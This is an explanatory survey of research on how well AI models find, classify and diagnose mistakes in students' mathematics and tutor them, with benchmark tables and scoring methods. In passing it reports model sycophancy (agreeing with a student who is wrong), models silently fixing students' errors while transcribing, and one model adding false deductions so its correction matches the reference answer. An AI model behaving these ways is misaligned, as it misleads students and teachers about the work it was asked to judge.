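# How well AI models find mistakes in students' mathematics, and how they perform as tutors

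## What it means to find a mistake in a student's work

Teachers and software companies now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text, to mark students' mathematics, point out where a solution went wrong and tutor the student afterwards. Vision-language models (VLMs) also accept images, so they can work from a photograph of a student's page. Researchers at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were already writing programs to diagnose errors in children's arithmetic in the 1970s.

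"Finding a mistake" can refer to five tasks, and how well an AI model performs depends on which one it is given. Verification is deciding whether the work is correct. Error localisation is identifying the first wrong step. Classification is assigning the error to a category, diagnosis is identifying its cause, and remediation is responding in a way that helps the student correct it.

### Five tasks in one subtraction

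Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14. She has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 2 from 8 leaves 6, and 3 from 5 leaves 2.

A calculator can check the answer to a subtraction. Longer work is harder to check, and a marker may pass wrong work (a missed error) or mark right work wrong (a false alarm). Even a correct verdict reveals little about the pupil. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to both 52 − 38, which is wrong, and 58 − 32, which is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) studies cases like the second, in which a right answer hides a misconception, and reports that no earlier benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) covered them.

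*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) treats localisation as finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, which here is in the units column. The 2 in the tens column is wrong too, but only because the pupil never borrowed. In *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark of errors in synthetic mathematical problems, annotators mark the earliest violation and ignore later mistakes that follow from it. They drop any item with several independent errors that they cannot reliably put in order.

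The same error can be classified differently under different schemes, so a model's classification score means little unless the scheme is given. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) has five categories: a slip, a gap in knowledge, a misconception, the wrong choice of procedure, and a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together. There, the pupil's 26 is a misconception if she makes the error habitually. *MathDebugger* separates errors of logic from errors of computation, and in doubtful cases it counts an error as computational if the student set up the right expression. The pupil did, so her 26 is a computational error under this scheme. The Learning Agency's *AI in Math* (2024), a report on a workshop of researchers and teachers, distinguishes procedural errors, which concern the steps, from conceptual ones, which concern the principles behind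 them.

Diagnosis means working out why the pupil wrote 26. A misconception is a stable wrong rule or idea that produces predictable errors, while a slip is a mistake by someone who knows the right procedure. One answer seldom shows which it was, and the formal model in *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) allows a wrong answer to come from any of several faulty rules or from a slip. A second question helps to distinguish them. If the pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, she will answer 71 − 46 with 35. If she merely slipped the first time, she will probably write 25.

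A wrong diagnosis does harm when a teacher acts on it. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy called Max who subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253. His teacher does the arithmetic correctly but tells Max that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 in the hundreds column when he borrowed. Max has never borrowed. Like our pupil, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. He doesn't understand the explanation and concludes that he must be stupid.

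A model's score at detecting mistakes cannot stand in for its score at diagnosing the misconceptions behind them. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models separately on detection, diagnosis and remediation. Mistral-7B was the best of the five at judging whether students had made a mistake, on a set that mixed right and wrong answers, but the worst at naming the misconception. When choosing from a list of 55 misconceptions, it was right at most 25.5% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.5% on the same list, though its detection was only middling. Results from five small models are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

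### BUGGY and the list of faulty rules

The idea that wrong answers follow rules owes much to John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, whose 1978 paper used the programming term "bug" for a small fault in an otherwise correct procedure. Their program, BUGGY, relied on a map that divided subtraction into parts, such as finding the difference between two digits, deciding whether to borrow, and borrowing across a zero. Most parts had two or three faulty versions. The program could substitute a faulty version, work through the same problems as a student, and diagnose that fault if the answers matched. For 15300 − 9522 alone, the map generated more than twenty different wrong answers. One was 14222, which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Ben-Zeev describes this bug as common among students learning to subtract.

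Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises how Brown and Burton used their list of bugs to analyse 1,325 pupils' answers to a 15-question subtraction test. On more than 20% of the answer sheets, every answer was exactly what one bug would produce. Another 20% were strongly consistent with a bug but did not match it perfectly. The analysis also identified 107 pupils who borrowed from zero incorrectly and so got all six questions that required it wrong. Their scores of 60% had not revealed this fault.

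In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) hold that saying a pupil "has" a bug means predicting both which questions the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They also suggest that many bugs arise when a pupil with an incomplete procedure reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking 1 from 0, and improvises a way past it.

Even people who can subtract well find this kind of diagnosis hard. Brown and colleagues gave 24 student teachers sets of four wrongly worked sums, and seven of the sets had a consistent bug. Before any training, the student teachers explained the whole pattern in 55 of 168 cases. After about an hour and a half of playing a diagnostic game with BUGGY, they explained it in 75. They left about 50 cases unattempted each time, so speed accounts for part of the difficulty.

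Brown and VanLehn describe BUGGY's approach as explaining errors through a set of prespecified bugs. Its weakness was that this set grew only as researchers worked by hand through the answers it could not explain. Eventually, thousands of tests yielded few new bugs. Still, Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (John Burton, not BUGGY's co-author), wrote that the subtraction programs of the period failed to diagnose about half of children, even though subtraction is one of the best-mapped skills in the curriculum.

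An LLM doesn't need a list of known errors, so it can comment on a geometry proof or a badly laid out equation that nobody has catalogued, in words a child might follow. But BUGGY's diagnosis had a built-in check, because it was a procedure that reproduced the pupil's digits. An LLM describes the mistake in a sentence, and someone else has to check whether the rule it describes would have led to the pupil's answer.

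Researchers often give the model a list of misconceptions to choose from, because free-text diagnoses are hard to score. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to choose among 55 algebra misconceptions. A good result on this task shows that the model can recognise a familiar misconception in a list, but not whether it would identify that misconception without the list.

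In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) applied BUGGY's strict test to LLMs. They turned 101 faulty rules from the education literature into runnable programs, showed nine models one wrong answer by an imaginary pupil, and asked what the same pupil would write for a differently worded question. For example, a model might see √(x² + 25) evaluated as x + 5, then be asked about a walk of 8 blocks east and 3 north. The models solved 66% of the problems correctly but predicted the pupil's next wrong answer only 40% of the time. Showing them the pupil's working raised their prediction accuracy to 46.5%.

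### Where the wrong answers come from

Testing how well a marker finds mistakes requires work whose mistakes are already known. Researchers use work from students or models, or deliberately add mistakes to correct solutions.

Only real student work can show how well a system handles the mistakes students actually make, in the proportions in which they make them, and the mess around them. But nobody knows for certain what the student was thinking, so the "true" diagnosis is an annotator's inference. The question format matters too. *Teaching Machines to Spot Human Errors in Math Assignments* (Mollenkamp, 2025) describes a competition to predict misconceptions from multiple-choice answers and short written explanations, using data from the British company Eedi. Jim Malamut, an education researcher at Stanford, objected that some questions, such as picking the largest of several decimals, shed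 little light on understanding. Eedi's co-founder Simon Woodhead answered that multiple choice lets a teacher scan a whole class quickly, and that longer explanations can then support a closer look. Both points are fair, but predicting which option a pupil ticked demonstrates less ability than reading a page of working.

Solutions written by a model are easy to produce in large numbers and neatly divided into steps. They contain real errors, but these may not resemble a nine-year-old's, because the model has read a great deal of mathematics. The same doubt applies to simulated students, which are LLMs told to play a pupil with a given misconception. Lee and colleagues had simulated students talk to LLM tutors and then attempt a new problem. When the tutor had the correct diagnosis, 76.6% of the students succeeded, compared with 80.8% when the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong one,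 a difference that was not statistically significant. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have been able to recover under almost any tutoring when a real child would not. Using simulated students avoided misleading real children, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Injected errors are mistakes that researchers put into correct solutions, so their position and type are known in advance. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used 42 solutions made this way, each checked by hand to confirm that it contained exactly one intended error, which makes it easy to score whether a model has located the error. *ProJudge* (2025) instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to insert several realistic, common mistakes into each correct solution. The mistakes a model inserts may not match those students commonly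 make in class, and a solution altered at one step may be recognisable as altered if the later steps no longer follow from it.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examines whether models can be trained to correct their own work. The researchers trained models on injected errors and tested them separately on injected errors and on errors the models made themselves. As the title indicates, the training did not produce self-correction. A model's success on injected errors is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on errors that arise on their own.

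### Scoring a marker

Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when right and wrong answers are unequal in number, as they usually are in a classroom. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a marker that passes every answer scores 90% but catches no errors. A marker that catches 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 correct answers scores 89%, though most teachers would prefer it.

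| Measure | Passes everything | Catches 8 of 10 errors, wrongly flags 9 of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Errors caught | 0% | 80% |
| Correct work left alone | 100% | 90% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| F1 for errors | 0 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real errors caught and the share of correct work left alone. A marker that passes everything, fails everything or tosses a coin gets about 50%, so scores on exam-marking benchmarks such as SAGE should be compared with that baseline.

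Some test sets consist entirely of wrong answers, and a model that leans towards "incorrect" can score well on them without being able to tell right from wrong. Lee and colleagues found that their five models scored better on two such sets when they saw more of the conversation between student and tutor. On a set where 75% of the answers were correct, the same extra context made all five worse. The share of errors they caught there rose from 56.5% to 79.3%, while the share of correct work they left alone fell from 44.4% to 20.2%. The average of the two shares was about 50% both times, so the models had become more likely to mark work as wrong but no better at telling right from wrong.

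F1 combines two rates into one score that is low if either rate is low. For errors, the rates are usually the share of real errors caught and the share of flags that are justified. In the table, only 8 of the second marker's 17 flags were justified (47%), which lowers its F1 to 0.59. Some studies instead compute F1 separately for wrong and right answers and average the results (macro F1), which raises the score of the marker that passes everything from 0 to 0.47.

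First-error accuracy measures localisation as the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the first wrong step. Naming the step after it gets no credit. The score depends on the length of the solution, because a random guess is right one time in four on a four-step solution and one time in twelve on a twelve-step one.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Lee and colleagues compared human judgements of whether simulated students had understood with those of a simple program that looked for the exact expected answer. The two agreed on 60% of dialogues, but the humans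 passed 88% of the students and the program passed 52%, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51.5%, giving a kappa of 0.175.

Human markers do not agree perfectly either, and how closely they agree depends on the task. For short mathematics answers in the main US national school assessment, The Learning Agency reports agreement between human scorers above 0.95 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was only 0.51 to 0.55 among the three people who judged understanding in Lee and colleagues' dialogues.

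## Three answers to the question of reliability

Researchers disagree about whether models handle students' mistakes reliably, largely because they make different comparisons. Some compare a model with an overworked human marker and conclude that it is good enough to use under supervision. Others compare how a model handles wrong work and right work, and conclude that finding errors is a separate skill, and one at which models are weaker. A third group compares scoring methods and concludes that the scores are not yet enough to settle the question. Several researchers supply evidence for more than one of these conclusions.

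### Good enough, with a teacher checking

The case for supervised use starts from the shortage of teachers' time. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes calculus courses in which teaching assistants face thousands of handwritten solutions under tight deadlines and return little or no explanation with the marks. The shortage is worse for tutoring, which needs one adult for each child. Eedi, which ran a trial of an AI tutor in British schools with Google DeepMind, calls this "an impossible scaling problem". For both grading and tutoring, the proposal is that a model produces a first draft and a person makes the final decision.

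In the Eedi trial, LearnLM, a family of Google models built for teaching, drafted the messages, and human tutors had the final say on each one. The tutors reported that the model did the hard work of interpreting what students had typed and writing replies, which let them support several students at once. They intervened most often because the model's questioning was frustrating the student or its tone was cold. Eedi concludes that the model supplies the logic and the tutor protects the student from its bluntness. The trial had 165 students, and Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, calls it "a small exploratory trial". That is a better description than the one given by Ben Caulfield, the company's chief executive, who calls it "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver good tutoring at scale.

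Schaus and Ronval (2026), of the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, are the boldest advocates of AI marking. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, they had models mark 1,752 handwritten scripts from an engineering entrance examination, and they call the method "reliable, low-cost, and transparent". They first argue that human marking is not a fixed standard. Some examiners are more severe than others, and examiners become less consistent as they tire. An average script gets a higher mark after a run of weak ones than after a run of strong ones, and messy handwriting lowers marks even when examiners try to ignore it.

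Their procedure aims to remove some of these effects. The model receives one cropped answer at a time, with a list of criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion and writes its reasons, and an ordinary program adds up the points. The previous script cannot influence the mark because the model does not receive it. An examiner who doubts a mark can read the reasons.

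Schaus and Ronval also checked by hand the scripts on which the model and the examiners differed most, and found that the model was sometimes right. On one blank answer, an examiner had clicked "100% correct" instead of the neighbouring "question not answered". Students who lost marks to such slips generally complained, but those who gained marks had no reason to, so errors in students' favour stayed in the official record. Some apparent model errors were therefore examiner errors, but Schaus and Ronval do not say how many, so it is unclear how much of the gap these errors explain.

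Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark in which models mark handwritten university work, supports the claim of low cost. In November 2026, GLM 5.3 Flash, a compact open-weight model, scored about two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and cost roughly a forty-fifth as much.

Advocates of supervised use differ on how much human review is needed. Schaus and Ronval discuss it mainly for unusual scripts, such as one where the student continues the answer outside its box. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues in Brussels required a person to accept or overrule every mark (*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mark each answer five times, hoping that disagreement among the five marks would show which answers had been marked unreliably. No threshold of disagreement separated harmless variation from real errors, so they could not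 safely check only the flagged answers.

Checking all of the model's marks uses up much of the time it saves. The Brussels graders worked about 23% faster when they could see the model's marks, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 41%. Seeing those marks may also sway the checker. Most of the graders' own marks fell closer to the model's when they saw them, which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues take as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. Anchoring makes marks more consistent, but it also makes checkers less likely to notice the model's mistakes, and the case for supervised use depends on their noticing.

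Most advocates therefore give the model a limited role. Yu and colleagues gave students the model's marks for reference only, and the teaching assistants' marks remained official. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, want "auditable teaching assistants rather than autonomous graders". They define an auditable assistant as one that follows the instructor's criteria instead of its own preferences, shows the evidence for each mark and flags uncertain cases.

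### A separate and weaker skill

A teacher's check is less reassuring if models fail most often on the students who most need help. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* and trace the problem to how developers build models. Developers compete on how well their models solve mathematical problems, so they train them mostly on correct mathematics. A model trained this way has learned what a good solution looks like, and may report that solution when a student has written something else. Lucy and colleagues found signs of this when they asked eleven vision-language models about schoolchildren's handwritten work.

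On this view, making models better at solving problems would not fix the fault. Lucy and colleagues compare wrong mathematics with abusive language, which developers want a model to recognise but not to write. To help students, a model has to understand their mistakes without making them, and the paper suggests that training on erroneous work might teach this. Lucy and colleagues also want researchers to report results for right and wrong work separately. A model can have a good average even if it reads struggling students' work badly, and a school that relied on that average could widen the gap between struggling and strong students.

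Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. A marker has to know how to solve the problem and compare the student's steps with that solution. They gave the models a correct reference solution, so any remaining failures had to come from the comparison, and many remained. A model tuned for solving mathematics did worst of the six they tested, and whether a model could solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would find the student's first wrong step. They call the ability the models lacked meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and ask for work aimed directly at it.

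One of their results also supports the case for supervised use. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, from the same family of models that Eedi's tutors supervised, came first most often. Its lead was sometimes less than a point, but its results fit the idea that finding errors is a separate skill that developers can train.

This evidence is weakened by its age. Srivatsa and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Lucy and colleagues tested models released in 2025. If developers still train mostly on correct mathematics, the cause these researchers describe persists, but its effect may have shrunk. The most recent sign that the effect remains is Vals AI's November 2026 table, where all ten leading models missed real errors more often than they deducted marks for correct work.

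Another possible explanation for the failures on handwritten work is that the models cannot read it. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) attributes 87% of its best model's marking errors to faulty transcription and the rest to misapplied criteria. But errors of reading are hard to separate from errors of judgement, because a model's bias toward correct work can cause it to misread a page. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini occasionally corrected students' mistakes as it transcribed them. An explicit instruction not to do so reduced such corrections to fewer than 2% of their samples. A tally of errors would count each of these as a transcription failure, even though the cause is the one Lucy and colleagues propose.

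### Scores that depend on the scorer

Both arguments so far assume that researchers can tell when a model is right. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) doubt this for the harder judgements in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. They asked two trained raters why students in tutoring sessions had gone wrong, and the raters often disagreed until they had discussed the cases. Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers are tempted to ask several models and trust the majority. In their study, however, models from three companies agreed with one another far more than with the humans and leaned towards the same mistaken diagnosis, so a majority vote could not correct the error.

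They propose treating neither human nor model labels as the truth. Raters should settle disputed cases by going back to the evidence, and both people and models should be allowed to say they cannot tell. Some disagreement may be no one's fault, because a transcript leaves out the student's written work, tone of voice and gestures, any of which might have settled the case.

Lee and colleagues kept the tutoring conversations the same and changed only the rule for deciding whether the student had succeeded afterwards, and the success rate almost doubled. Changing the tutor, the teaching strategy or the diagnosis given to the tutor made much less difference. They conclude that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the rule used, and ask researchers to report at least two automatic measures, say how much these disagree, and add a human baseline.

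Lee and colleagues do not fully agree with Cohn and colleagues, however. They defend the more generous rule partly on the grounds that four LLM judges, models used to score other models' answers, gave similar results. Cohn and colleagues distrust this kind of agreement. Lee and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the LLM judges closely matched the majority verdict of three people on 200 conversations.

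The marks a model gives also depend on its instructions. Sapkota and Murshed gave six model configurations a strict prompt and then one that was more generous with partial credit. The generous prompt brought every configuration's marks closer to the instructors' on average, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended it weakened the correlation between the model's total marks and the instructors' from 0.58 to 0.34. Whether the generous prompt is an improvement therefore depends on whether an instructor cares more about matching the size of the instructors' marks or their ranking of the students. The figures are rough because they come from only 28 students and a single exam, but instructors would still have to choose between the two aims if there were more data.

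Vals AI found that adding one sentence telling models not to give students the benefit of the doubt changed scores by up to 4.5 points and changed which model came first. Only about two points separated the top five models. Rankings may also differ from one set of scripts to another. GLM 5.3 Flash ranks above Gemini 3.8 Flash on SAGE, but Schaus and Ronval found Gemini closer to the examiners' marks on all four of their exams. The difference on SAGE is small enough to be noise, which is also a reason not to choose a marker from the table.

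A single score is therefore weak evidence that models are either good or bad at this work, though some judgements are less open to doubt than others. Giving full marks to a blank page is wrong by anyone's standard, so Schaus and Ronval can fairly count it as the examiner's error. But when a recording breaks off halfway through a child's explanation, there may be no correct diagnosis for a model to match.

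### Common ground and open disputes

None of these researchers proposes removing people altogether, though Schaus and Ronval come closest, and none bases the case for models on how well the models solve problems. Both advocates and sceptics report that results depend heavily on how the instructor words the criteria, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that the marking key mattered more than any other part of their system.

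The disputes that remain come down to seven questions.

1. Does solving a problem well help a model find a mistake in it? Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar think it helps very little. An advocate of supervised use can answer that marking is an easier task than theirs, because the marker usually has a list of the errors to look for.

2. When a model misdescribes a wrong answer on paper, is the handwriting or the mathematics to blame? Levine and colleagues' tally points to the handwriting. Lucy and colleagues had a sample of the pages redrawn cleanly, and the gap between right and wrong work remained.

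3. How close to an examiner's mark is close enough, and can better instructions cure leniency? Vals AI noticed that Claude Sonnet 5.5 often saw an error and let it go as a typo, whereas Kimi K3 barely responded to the stricter sentence, apparently because it had not seen the errors at all. An instruction can change what a model forgives, but it is unlikely to help with errors the model does not see.

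4. Can a model name the cause of a mistake, and is there always one cause to name? Cohn and colleagues found that models blamed a gap in understanding too readily. A tutor they interviewed feared that a child who had merely slipped would come to believe she was bad at mathematics.

5. What should count as success for a tutor? Eedi counts whether the student corrects the mistake and can then solve a new problem. Lee and colleagues showed how much turns on who judges the new answer, and by what rule.

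6. Does a model keep to a correct verdict when the student objects? Models are prone to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. SAGE, DrawEduMath and the first-error tests cannot measure this, because each asks for a judgement and stops there.

7. Do students learn more? Schaus and Ronval checked that the model's comments fitted the script they were written for, and left open whether the comments help anyone. Lee and colleagues used simulated students, which cannot answer the question. Eedi worked with real ones, but its tutors could rewrite any message before a student learned from it, so its results are about a model and a tutor together.

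## Does solving a problem well mean finding mistakes well?

A marker has to both solve the problem and compare the student's steps with a correct solution. Skill at mathematics may help less with the comparison, because a step can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct.

*MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025) includes a real student's answer to a problem about two trains of equal length. They run in the same direction at 46 and 36 km/h, and the faster passes the slower in 144 seconds. How long is each train? The student subtracted the speeds, converted the difference to metres per second, multiplied by 144 and answered 400 metres. Each calculation is right, but in overtaking the faster train gains the length of both trains, so each is 200 metres long. A model that can solve the problem will recognise that 400 is wrong. To help the student, it also has to identify the mistake, which was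 to take the combined length of the trains for the length of one.

There is fairly good evidence that models that solve more problems also find more mistakes, though with some awkward exceptions. The evidence that a given model finds more mistakes in solutions to problems it can itself solve is poor.

### Locating the error with the answer supplied

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* focuses on comparing how well models solve problems with how well they find mistakes. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar gave six models math problems, each with a wrong solution in numbered steps, and asked which step was the first wrong one. One dataset, VtG, has 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test of arithmetic reasoning. The other, the test portion of PRM800K, has 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Solutions average about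 six steps in VtG and thirteen in PRM800K, so random guesses are right 18.3% and 9.5% of the time.

Models wrote the solutions in both datasets, although the paper describes them as students' solutions. Daheim, Macina and colleagues built VtG in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), using the wrong solutions from an earlier tutoring dataset. The makers of that earlier dataset had run GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fifty times on each problem and kept the most common wrong solution. Teachers then marked the first wrong step in each solution for VtG. A second teacher marked a tenth of them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.75). PRM800K's solutions also came from a model, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues note in *ProcessBench* (2024). The scores therefore measure how well models find other models' mistakes. Daheim and colleagues used model-written work because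 real students' work is sensitive, and they acknowledge that students may skip steps or use looser notation.

Srivatsa and colleagues tried three prompts. The first gave the model only the problem and the wrong solution. The second added the reference solution. The third had the model correct the wrong solution using the reference solution, making only the necessary changes, and then compare the two versions. The results on VtG, in percent, were as follows.

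| Model | Solves the problem itself | Finds first error: problem only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 83.9 | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 92.2 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 83.1 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
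| Random guess | – | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Even when given the reference solution, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the errors. Of these misses, 53% were off by one step, compared with 32% for random guesses.

The prompt made the test harder than necessary by telling the models to write only the step number, so they could not write out their reasoning first. None of the six was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The test was easy in one respect, though, because models could not wrongly flag a correct solution when every solution contained an error.

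A corrected version of the student's solution helps more than a reference solution because the reference may use a different method. In one VtG problem, about kitchens on a space station, the wrong solution introduces an unknown *x* and takes six steps, while the reference solution takes three and never uses *x*. The two share no intermediate value until the wrong solution's fourth step, so a model cannot compare them line by line. The corrected version keeps the *x* and the layout, so the mistake is at the first line where it differs from the student's. Llama 3 70B, the weakest general model, gained the most, scoring 12 points higher than with the reference solution, while GPT-4o gained one point. This suggests that much of the weaker models' difficulty was in matching the reference solution to the student's.

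Qwen2.5-Math, an Alibaba model tuned for solving mathematics, did no better than guessing at finding mistakes when it was given its own corrected version of the student's solution. Srivatsa and colleagues found that its corrections often left the student's first mistake in place, then added false deductions so that the final answer matched the reference. The corrected version therefore agreed with the student at the wrong step, even though the model could solve that step when it worked on the problem alone. In a hand check of 90 corrections from the six models, about 70% of Qwen's were sound, against at least 93% for each of the others. These faulty corrections explain why its score fell with the corrected version, but not why it fell from 45.0% to 30.4% when the model received only the reference solution. On PRM800K, the reference solution raised its score.

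The kind of mistake mattered too. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step well after the one where the mistake occurred. This fits the train example, where the arithmetic stays correct after the reasoning goes wrong. Misunderstandings are the largest category of VtG errors, at 29%.

### Does solving the problem predict finding the error?

Srivatsa and colleagues computed a phi coefficient for 36 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The coefficient is 0 when solving a problem and finding the error in it are unrelated, and 1 when they always go together. It never exceeded 0.134. They also trained a classifier to predict which errors a model would find. Whether the model had solved the problem accounted for 1.1% of the classifier's decisions, while the similarity between the student's solution and the one supplied for comparison accounted for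 17.9%. The method they used to calculate these percentages tends to favour features with many possible values over yes-or-no ones, so 1.1% is probably too low, but this bias does not affect the phi coefficients.

Some of this independence comes from the design, because a model that has the reference solution doesn't need to solve the problem. But the coefficients were also tiny when the models had only the problem and the wrong solution. On PRM800K, where the models failed to solve many of the problems, none of these coefficients exceeded 0.071.

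The comparison between models gives a different impression. On PRM800K the results, again in percent, were:

| Model | Solves the problem itself | Finds first error: problem only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 87.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
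| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.2 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Random guess | – | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Apart from Qwen2.5-Math, the five other models rank in exactly the same order at solving problems as at finding errors with the reference solution or the corrected version. This fits the ordinary expectation that a stronger model is better at both. Srivatsa and colleagues give this pattern little attention and emphasize Qwen, a real counterexample that is the best solver but nearly the worst at locating errors. The pattern does not appear on the easier VtG problems, perhaps because all six models could solve most of them.

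### A contrary result and a probable numbering fault

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, report a link within individual models between solving problems and assessing solutions, which Srivatsa and colleagues did not find. Their data come from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, compiled by Alibaba's Qwen team. People with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution, with access to a reference solution. The team kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed, and discarded about 30%. ProcessBench also contains fully correct solutions, so false alarms lower a model's score.

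Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 of the problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, and separately find the first error in the ProcessBench solution or declare it correct. They ran both tasks three times. On MATH, GPT-5 judged the solution correctly in 70.5% of the cases where it had solved the problem and 24.6% of those where it had not. On GSM8K the figures were 50.2% and 16.1%. GPT-4 had similar gaps.

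Other numbers in the paper are hard to believe. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the GSM8K problems but only 30.5% of the MATH problems, whereas GPT-4o, an older model, solved 76% of the PRM800K problems, which also come from MATH. Answers in GSM8K are plain numbers, while those in MATH may be fractions, roots or expressions with several equivalent forms. A scoring program that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form would produce this result.

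The scores on solutions that contain an error are even odder. GPT-4 located 4.7% of the errors in GSM8K, and GPT-5 4.8%. The faulty GSM8K solutions average 5.3 steps, so a marker who knew each contained an error and picked a step at random would be right about 19% of the time. Zheng and colleagues had already tested GPT-4o on the same set, and it located 70.0%.

A published example suggests the cause. The problem is to compute tan 315°, and the solution wrongly states that in the fourth quadrant sine is positive and cosine negative. ProcessBench labels this error 2, meaning the third step, because it numbers steps from zero. GPT-4 quoted the claim, correctly explained why it was false and called it step 3, counting from one. The scoring counted this as a miss. Zhang and colleagues discuss the case as a sound critique that failed a strict test, but if the same mismatch ran through the whole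 experiment, nearly every correctly located error would be scored as a miss. The mismatch would not affect verdicts on correct solutions, because these have their own code, −1.

The scores fit that pattern closely. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4 in the new study and GPT-4o in Zheng and colleagues' original tests both scored 91.2%. On MATH, they scored 72.9% and 76.6% respectively. The two studies' results differ much only where a step number is involved, so a numbering fault is the most likely explanation. It cannot account for every miss, though. In another published case, for example, the label was 2 and GPT-4 answered 5.

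The fault also undermines the main finding. About 95% of the credit that GPT-5 received for assessing GSM8K solutions came from approving correct ones, so its score on an item depended mostly on whether the solution was correct. Models write more correct solutions to easy problems, and GPT-5 also solves easy problems more often. Success at solving and success at assessing would therefore be correlated even if the marker approved every solution without reading it. Zhang and colleagues warn that item difficulty may explain the association. The GSM8K comparison also rests on few failures. GPT-5 failed to solve a problem in only about 31 of 1,200 attempts, so its 16.1% on unsolved problems represents about five successful assessments.

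### What the reasoning models changed

ProcessBench's original scores are a better guide to how solving problems and finding mistakes are related across models. The table gives the percentage of errors each model located exactly and the percentage of correct solutions it accepted as correct.

| Model | Tested by | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: correct work passed | MATH: errors located | MATH: correct work passed |
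|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zhang and colleagues | 4.7 | 91.2 | 10.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues | 4.8 | 97.1 | 7.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | Zheng and colleagues | 70.0 | 91.2 | 54.4 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Zheng and colleagues | 62.8 | 96.9 | 46.3 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Zheng and colleagues | 49.8 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Zheng and colleagues | 81.6 | 95.3 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
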